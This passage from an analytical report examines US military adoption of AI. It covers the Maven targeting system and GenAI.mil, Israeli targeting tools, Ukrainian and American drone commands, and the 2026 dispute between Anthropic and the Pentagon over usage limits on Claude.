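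The corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of such exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how company engineers sat beside soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. Intelligence officials objected to the shift to artillery because it took money they had planned to spend on their own analysis. But Horowitz's 2018 prediction that the military would adopt Maven fairly easily has held up well. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 users, assuming Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months.

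On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

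Probasco told DefenseScoop that the armed services don't start organizing training and maintenance for a tool until it becomes a program of record. She also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, seems to share her concern about formal programs. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) complained that earlier programs of record often delivered tools that were already obsolete. Regular funding will help Maven last, but it could also bring the delays it had avoided.

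### From detection to strike

A targeting cell is the group of staff who turn reports about the enemy into requests to fire. With Maven, according to Probasco and CSIS, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Gather. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
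2. Detect. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. Check. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. Select. Staff decide which of the confirmed objects are lawful targets and put them in order of priority.
5. Match. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to target. An operator picks one.
6. Approve. The request goes up the chain of command for a decision.
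7. Strike and assess. The unit fires, and analysts study new images to judge the damage.

People still decide whether a label is correct, whether a target is lawful, which weapon to use and whether to fire, but the software determines what they look at first. If it fails to flag a truck, the truck may go unexamined, and no officer has to sign for the omission.

Maven also uses large language models, until recently Anthropic's Claude, to answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but outsiders cannot check either number.

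A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that, as a program of record, Maven might change from a system for understanding the battlefield into one for command and control, which he called fundamentally different. Units might then do their targeting directly on the platform, he said, instead of handing possible targets to people for review. Feinberg's memo makes AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.

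Maven had its largest test in the war with Iran in early 2026. Stanley testified that, within weeks, Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut the time needed for targeting from days to seconds. CSIS reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, which it calls ten times what was possible before Maven. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American and allied aircraft made more than 15,500 strikes against ground forces in about 30 days, or some 500 a day. Counting rules differ, but the American military could strike hundreds of targets a day long before Maven. The larger change is probably in how many people and hours each target requires.

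The Pentagon's publicity has made Maven look more autonomous than it is. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley took a target from detection to strike order in a few clicks. Another former official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), said viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

### Twenty people and two thousand

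The most widely quoted evidence on staffing comes from Probasco's study, which reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000.

Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study does not define "performance", give figures for either cell or cite a source for the comparison. The two cells may have processed the same number of targets per day, spent the same time on each target, or both.

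The comparison also leaves out several things that matter in a war:

- The enemy. The corps fired at practice targets in its own exercises. The cell in Iraq had to find real forces that were trying to hide, often near civilians.
- Accuracy. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. It did worse outside deserts.
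- Other workers. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped to develop the system. The 20 people are only those in the cell, while the 2,000 may include support staff.

Cukor's description of the old work allows a rough check. He said in 2026 that analysts had spent about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analyzing it. Even if Maven made collection instant, the work would be at most about 33 times faster (1 ÷ 0.03), and a staff of 2,000 would shrink to about 60. Getting down to 20 would require analysis to become three times faster too, or a narrower way of counting staff. Cukor was speaking loosely, so the calculation can't disprove the comparison, but it suggests that very large staff cuts are plausible and that a hundredfold cut needs more explanation than the study gives.

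### Israel's target lists

Sullivan cites Israel's reported rise from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, who was describing the 11-day war of May 2021. They compare ordinary years with a war, when a military has more surveillance and more staff looking for targets, so AI does not account for the whole increase.

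The best-known Israeli systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender, which rates people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. Some said they had spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

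The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts verify each target independently. If the officers' 10 percent error rate is right, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 marked by mistake. The military has not released data that would let outsiders test either account.

### Whether scale changes the kind of war

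In both countries, an officer still approves each strike, and no unit has lost its mission. By this report's definitions, both militaries have absorbed the technology, no matter how many targets it produces.

But approval matters only if the officer has enough time and information to refuse. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. At five minutes per decision, they would get through only 240 an hour. Some decisions are easy, such as dismissing a duplicate, but weighing civilian harm usually isn't. To reach 1,000 without rushing, the Army would have to add officers or let software settle the easier cases. Using software this way would move decisions out of the chain of command, even if the organization chart stayed the same.

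More targets can also prolong a war. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that the Israeli air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier campaigns in Gaza. A shortage of targets gives leaders a reason to stop or to choose more carefully. A steady supply removes that reason and changes how a military fights, because commanders can continue an air campaign they would once have had to wind down.

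So a large enough increase in scale can become a change in kind without a formal reorganization. The sign would be that human review no longer changes the outcome. The most useful evidence would be how often officers reject the targets that software proposes, and whether that rate falls as the lists get longer. Neither military publishes those figures.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has far less dramatic uses. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini approved for sensitive but unclassified information. Two months later, every military branch except the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had adopted it as its standard AI platform, DefenseScoop reported. By September 2026 the Pentagon was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

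Officials' user numbers are easy to misread. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the number of people using AI had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, and that they used it "every day", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. But the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, counted only slightly more than 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil in its first six months. For Michael's claim to hold, almost everyone who had tried GenAI.mil would have had to use it daily.

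The latest figure is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two thirds of the 3 million people with access. Officials counted about half a million of them as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Regular heavy use is therefore much less common than access, though still very high for a tool less than a year old.

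Most of the known uses are administrative. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised the platform for writing memos, making slides and preparing award nominations, but some doubted it could do much more. The AI office has started adding a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. Users had built more than 100,000 custom agents by mid-2026.

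The reported time savings are large. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division worked with a Pentagon team on an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

These examples come from the people promoting the tools, and the savings apply to single tasks. If a five-person office works 10,000 hours a year, saving 195 hours on one annual report frees less than 2% of its time. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had not released error rates for GenAI.mil. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the saved time goes into checking the results or correcting mistakes later.

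### Contracts and pressure from above

The sums are modest by Pentagon standards. The four AI contracts of mid-2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, and the Pentagon may spend much less.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders have put more pressure on the organization. His January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. He told the AI office to measure how fast its main projects put AI into use and to report at least monthly, and he promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that block progress, according to Air University.

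Under the strategy, exercises that make too little use of AI face a funding review. This is a weaker penalty than an automatic cut, but it gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps them. The number of users, or of exercises with AI, is therefore less convincing evidence that the tools are useful. The rule could still do some good by getting reluctant officers to experiment. The German army experimented aggressively with tanks in the 1930s, and it learned as much from what it dropped, such as its separate tank battalions, as from what it kept. But a rule that rewards only the presence of AI gives officers no credit for finding that a tool doesn't work.

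### Changes of name, workload and authority

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows a September executive order that changed the government's term for AI, and it does not mark a technical breakthrough. Under Marine Corps guidance, the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In October, a logistics official was already calling well-organized supply records "SI-ready", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

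The office kept its programs, contracts and partnerships. Earlier changes to its authority, made under its old name, were more important. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg's March 2026 memo then transferred administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System to the AI office from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images.

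| Type of change | Examples | Effect on who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI office becomes the Super Intelligence Office | None |
| Workload | Marines file situation reports through Maven; an agent cuts a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 | Little or none, since the same units do the work |
| Authority | AI office moves under Michael; it takes over the running of the Maven Smart System | One existing office gains responsibility from another |

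The changes in workload are the most widespread. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, and staff now also use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps gave all its commands access on October 1. But in one month last summer, only about 5,500 Marines used the system, roughly 3% of the active force. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, said in October that tools should fit into people's existing work, which is close to what absorption means.

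The transfer of Maven is a real but small reorganization. An intelligence agency lost responsibility for a growing program, and the AI office gained it along with the prospect of a regular budget. No combatant command or armed service lost a mission. That could change if Maven becomes the system through which commanders issue orders. Feinberg has asked for a plan that considers a new department-wide manager to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. Such a manager could take decisions away from the services that now build their own networks. The former official who discussed Maven's command role warned that making it the main platform would lock the Pentagon into Palantir's software for a decade.

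It has become less clear who has authority inside the renamed office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only Stanley and Mapes as leaders. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven program and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

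## New commands for drones in Ukraine and the United States

Drones put more pressure on old military organizations than Maven or GenAI.mil, neither of which took a mission from an armed service, because drones compete with tanks, artillery and crewed aircraft for money and need their own pilots and technicians. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. In September 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star American command for them.

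### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

In the first two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian units got many of their drones from volunteers and charities. Brigades often chose their own models and trained their own pilots, so good methods spread unevenly. By the winter of 2023–24, Ukraine was short of artillery shells and infantry. In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces. He wanted dedicated posts and units for drone work, better training, a way to collect what soldiers had learned, and higher production.

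The branch got its first commander that June, but ordinary brigades kept their own drone companies and battalions. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader who took command in June 2025, has said that his forces make up about 2% of the military and account for about a third of the Russian targets it destroys. He has an interest in reporting a high figure, and his forces' results may partly reflect the good pilots that elite units attract. Even if he is right, other units destroy about two thirds of the targets.

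Ukraine created a body with its own commander and staff, but its brigades kept their missions and most of the job of using drones in battle.

### How results reach the manufacturers

Brave1, a government agency founded in 2023, connects Ukrainian drone makers with money, test sites and military units. Its online market is part of a points system that works roughly like this:

1. A unit hits a target and uploads the video to the military's digital battle map.
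2. Officials check the video and award points. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40.
3. The unit spends its points on drones and other equipment in the Brave1 market.
4. Manufacturers see what units choose, talk to the soldiers who use it, and change the product.

Officials can shift the military's priorities by changing how many points each target is worth. In 2025, for example, they raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12. A ministry would normally need a new requirement and a new contract to redirect its purchases that quickly.

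The system rewards results that a camera can record, so a crew that forces the enemy to stay under cover may earn nothing. It also gives more drones to units that already fight well, though a struggling unit on a harder part of the front may need them more. But it lets combat results influence purchases within weeks, and American officials have tried to copy this.

### What share of losses drones cause

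In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told The New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. At about the same time, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

Both figures are rough, and they attribute to drones some losses that other weapons helped cause. For example, a mine may stop a vehicle before a drone destroys it. Watling and Reynolds also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best together with artillery. If an army replaced its artillery with drones because drones cause most of the losses, the drones might become less effective.

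### Remote control and AI guidance

Most of these drones have a human pilot, who finds the target on a video feed, decides whether to attack and flies the drone into it. Hills and jamming can break the radio link.

One way to counter jamming is to send the signal through a thin optical fiber that unwinds behind the drone. This method needs no AI. Another way is to use software that steers the drone during the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and image recognition keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. A fully autonomous drone would also search for targets and choose among them.

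Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who now works at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. With that increase, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. But Bondar also said that technology for flying with little or no human intervention has not yet fulfilled its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

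Ukraine therefore built its new branch mainly around cheap airframes, cameras and skilled pilots. This shows that a military under attack will reorganize around a new technology, but it is only indirect evidence about AI. If guidance software replaces most of the piloting, the branch may need fewer pilots and more programmers, and some of its units could become outdated.

### Two readings of the front

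People who see a new kind of war point to the strip of land along the front where drones can find and attack almost anything that moves. By 2025 it reached roughly 10 to 15 kilometers deep on each side. Tanks rarely attack in large groups there, infantry move in twos and threes, and some units use ground robots to bring supplies forward. The German attack in 1940 depended on gathering a large armored force, which would now lead to extremely heavy losses from cheap drones.

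Others see an old war of attrition with new tools. The front has moved slowly, and Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2024. Soldiers still dig trenches, lay mines and fire artillery, and infantry still has to hold the ground. In 2023, Biddle doubted that new technology had revolutionized the war and pointed out that both sides were losing tanks at rates similar to those of the Second World War. He made that comparison before drones did most of the killing, so it is weaker evidence now. His broader argument, that armies survive new weapons by spreading out and hiding, fits the infantry of 2025 quite well.

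Commanders have stopped doing things that used to work, and by that standard the way of fighting has clearly changed. The balance between Russia and Ukraine has changed much less, partly because Russia copied what succeeded. Russia set up its own unmanned forces in 2025, a year after Ukraine, which was a shorter lag than the two years by which Germany led in armored warfare.

### Replicator and the group that replaced it

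The United States began with a purchasing program, Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced in August 2023. It was supposed to field several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* reported that Replicator's funding was uncertain and that many people thought the timetable overly ambitious. Nathan Michael, the technology chief of the drone company Shield AI, expected to need another year to get a swarm of at least three aircraft ready.

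By August 2025 the Pentagon had received hundreds of vehicles instead of thousands. According to The Wall Street Journal, some were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build. Officials also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. Replicator left the existing services in charge of training people and writing tactics, so delivering the vehicles on time would still not have produced units ready to use them.

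The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group inside US Special Operations Command, which could buy equipment flexibly and work across the services, according to Inside Government Contracts. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief pointed out that this is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps.

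The group would not spend most of the money alone, though the comparison makes it look like a new armed service. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reported that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests technology with companies and said the services would help carry out many of the programs.

### A manager for unmanned systems

In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, meaning a permanent headquarters under an existing combatant command. US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, had just set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon would not say whether Hegseth meant that one. In June he instead created the post of manager for unmanned systems, which has power over purchases but not operations.

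Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* describes a portfolio of small and medium drones, unmanned boats and ground vehicles, swarm software, and defenses against enemy drones. The portfolio's manager decides when a program may move to its next stage, can stop a system that is not ready for production, and helps set budgets. The office can also impose technical standards, which might address Replicator's trouble getting drones from different companies to work together.

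Hegseth left several large projects with the services. The Navy kept its medium unmanned ship, its refueling drone and a long-range surveillance drone. The Air Force kept the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a semi-autonomous drone built to fly alongside crewed fighters. RAND's argument for mass relies on robotic aircraft like this one, but the manager mainly controls smaller drones, which threaten pilots' careers less.

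### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare it. Most combatant commands direct forces that the services have recruited, trained and equipped. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities" too, including influence over careers and purchases. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, he argued that civilian leaders can supply urgency, but lasting change has to be built into military commands.

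Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the deadlines that the two set on November 30:

- December 4, 2026: send guidance to the forces and tell the services how to set up careers in robotics.
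- December 31, 2026: discuss the proposed buying and service-like powers with Congress.
- January 7, 2027: nominate the first permanent commander.
- October 1, 2027: reach initial operational capability, when the command can begin some of its work.

Project Agincourt borrows heavily from Ukraine. Hegseth said the lesson of the war is that militaries need a system built to adapt, and that no one type of drone wins wars, MeriTalk reported. Under what he calls "warfighting acquisition", soldiers, engineers and companies will revise equipment together, and commanders near the front will have more say over spending. He wants to use realistic exercises, and combat where possible, to decide which systems to buy in quantity, according to Army Times.

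West and Strasiser wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". The Pentagon's related Drone Dominance program already uses contests, and the Utah start-up Vector, which finished fourth, will get an award to build 5,000 drones. That order alone is as large as Replicator's whole target of several thousand, though the drones have yet to be delivered.

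An exercise is a weaker test than the front in Ukraine because the organizers of an exercise decide what the enemy does. A drone that wins an American contest may fail against an opponent that changes its jammers the following week.

Private companies could also gain influence. Hegseth asked Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, to lead Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare. They are supposed to identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions by January 28, 2027, so people whose companies sell to the Pentagon will help define what it needs.

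### What the president can do without Congress

Press accounts disagree about whether the new command requires a new law. Vincent wrote that it must be authorized by statute. National Law Review, which goes into more detail, says the president can establish a combatant command under an existing law, 10 USC 161, and must notify Congress within 60 days. It treats Trump's re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019 as a precedent.

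The powers that would make this command unusual are another matter.

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Establish the command | The president, with notice to Congress |
| Appoint a four-star commander | The president, if the Senate confirms the nominee |
| Give it its own budget and buying powers, as Special Operations Command has | Probably Congress, by law |
| Let it use powers that the defense secretary already holds | The secretary, by delegation |
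| Provide new money | Congress |

West and Strasiser plan to rely on delegated powers if Congress does not act. That could let the command start on time, but a later secretary could withdraw those powers with a memo. A nomination in early January would also go to a new Senate. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Democrats take control of both chambers that month.

### Section 917

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June 2026, in Section 917 of its version of the annual defense policy bill. Congressional staff said the idea drew partly on Ukraine's new branch. The committee's Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command would have its own budget line, headquarters within each service, dedicated career paths and authority to test equipment. Its buying powers would be more limited than Hegseth wants and meant mainly for getting commercial drones quickly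 from online marketplaces.

Section 917 would allow the Pentagon to create the command but would not require it to. The committee's fact sheet, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), uses the phrase "permitting the establishment." That permission could matter even if the president can already act alone, because a budget line and career fields in law would be harder for a future administration to remove than powers delegated by the secretary.

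The provision appeared only in the Senate committee's bill. The House passed its own defense policy bill on July 22, 219 to 206, while the Senate failed to begin debate on its bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final act. Support for including the command looked doubtful at that point, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. As of early December 2026, Congress had neither enacted Section 917 nor formally rejected it.

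### Who keeps the money

Nearly all of the $54.6 billion request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the command's start-up money also depends on it. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, later said that the $350 billion defense package containing the money "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). He thought a version with around $100 billion for defense might have a better chance.

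In November, Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is less than 6% of the original request, but about thirteen times what the group received in 2026. Regular funding might also last longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress in drones, munitions and other fields needs steady annual increases and that one-time sums alone will not achieve it.

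Even a generous budget would leave much of the spending with the Army, Navy and Air Force. National Law Review expects the manager's office to stay small and the services to keep most procurement money. The office could then tell the services which drones to buy without becoming a large buyer itself. That is real power, but a service that dislikes an instruction has many ways to delay it, because it still employs the contracting officers and writes the training plans.

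West and Strasiser have promised that the new model "must strengthen the Services", according to MeriTalk. The promise should reduce opposition, but it also makes it harder to take missions or money from any of the Services.

### The Army's own command

Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle responded to Hegseth's speech the next day by ordering the creation of a US Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single executive post with central authority to buy autonomous systems. He also called for autonomous units across aviation, armor, artillery, engineering, supply and training, and for more robotics careers. By fiscal 2028, the Army wants to speed up the fielding of equipment including robotic combat vehicles, supply boats and machines for breaking through obstacles.

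The order could do more than a joint headquarters to change how the Army fights, because the Army trains the brigades and promotes their officers. It also protects the Army's position, because the joint command will have less to take over if the Army has its own command, buyer and specialists by October 2027.

The Army had already supplied 11 divisions and three other formations with nearly 1,500 "launched effects", drones that its aircraft and ground vehicles can release. That averages about 107 per formation, enough for experiments and some missions. Ukraine's units lose small drones in far greater numbers.

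The new command may not last. The Army founded a Futures Command in 2018 and merged it into a new training command in 2025.

### Drones as tools

Many critics accept that drones are important but think a combatant command is the wrong way to organize them. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command*, an opinion article that quotes three retired Air Force generals, argues that these commands exist for regions, missions or domains such as space and cyberspace, while drones are tools used in all of them. The United States has no joint Artillery Command, and a command for drones might lead to another for AI.

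One of the generals, James Poss, says the services should acquire more drones and the existing regional commanders should use them in combat. Another, Houston Cantwell, worries that a separate command would make it harder to combine drones with crewed aircraft. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment, which would make them poorly suited to central control.

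The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, also wrote to the Senate committee that the command would greatly complicate the development and use of unmanned systems. Its members have something to lose, but the objection is plausible. Britain's independent air force neglected support for ground troops between the world wars, and a separate drone force could favor the missions it can perform alone.

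U.S. Special Operations Command is the best precedent for a new drone command. In 1980 a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran failed, and eight service members died. Congress concluded that the services were neglecting special operations and created the command in a 1986 law, over the Pentagon's objections. The command has its own budget line and buys equipment that only special operations forces need. The services still recruit most of its people and supply standard equipment such as rifles and trucks.

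The critics' point that drones are not a domain would also count against a separate command for special operations, which are not a domain either. The better question is whether the services will give drones enough money, people and attention on their own. Replicator's shortfall and the Navy's decision against an armed successor to the X-47B suggest that they might not. The Army's new command and its launched effects suggest that at least one service has started to do so, although it is hard to know how much it would have done without pressure from Hegseth.

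But Special Operations Command is a precedent for only part of what Hegseth proposes. It is responsible for a fairly small force with unusual needs, and it leaves common equipment to the services. If every infantry squad carries a drone, drones are common equipment. A special command makes more sense for large swarms, long-range attack drones and unmanned boats, which need specialists and which the services may not want to pay for. Ukraine already divides the work roughly this way, with elite drone units in one branch and other drone pilots in ordinary brigades.

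Cyber Command's history suggests a slower path. It grew out of a series of task forces, became a sub-unified command in 2010 and became a full unified command in 2018. Project Agincourt allows one year, although it can build to a modest extent on the earlier drone groups. A congressional staffer told Inside Unmanned Systems that people in the Pentagon have long disagreed over whether central control should be permanent or should return to the services once a technology matures.

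A temporary command could be useful if it wrote common standards, trained the first specialists and forced the services to compete. But it could instead spend its time building a headquarters. Reversing the decision would not be unusual, since the first US Space Command lasted from 1985 to 2002 and Trump restored it 17 years later.

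## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over control of AI models

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops Claude, fought over whether a private supplier should keep any control over its AI models. The argument over drone commands, by contrast, is about which part of the government should control a new technology. The fullest public record of the Anthropic dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the undisputed facts.

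### Two limits on Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the military had its own versions, called Claude Gov, on other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, one of four AI contracts it signed that summer.

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even for offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

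In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* repeats press reports that give a different origin for the dispute. According to those reports, Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude in its operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon made its demand because it feared the company might object to some uses. The court record dates the demand to the fall before the operation, so the operation could at most have worsened an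 existing dispute.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

The talks broke down within two weeks:

- February 24: Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
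- February 26: Amodei publicly refused.
- February 27: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.
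- March 3: Hegseth signed the formal designation.
- March 4: Anthropic received the letter. That morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here."
- March 9: Anthropic sued in two courts.

The military kept using Claude in the meantime. Sullivan reports that it used the model as it began operations against Iran. CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), reported that the military used Claude to support the war after the talks collapsed. This did not violate Trump's order, which allowed for the phase-out.

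The Pentagon also had little choice because Claude was then the only AI system in its classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, until the military had replaced them. Maven used Claude to suggest courses of action, so the model may have influenced decisions about targets in Iran, but the extent of its influence isn't publicly known.

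### What each side argued

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

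In his memo, Michael also called Claude a black box and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. He later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

Having to consult Anthropic about how Claude may be used would be a serious problem in combat. A warship's last defense against missiles can choose and fire on targets by itself because a human would be too slow. If Claude were part of such a system, officers might need to know whether it counted as lethal autonomous warfare, and they could not wait for an answer from Anthropic's lawyers.

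In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical, but that current models were too unreliable for them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

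He argued that the law does too little to limit surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

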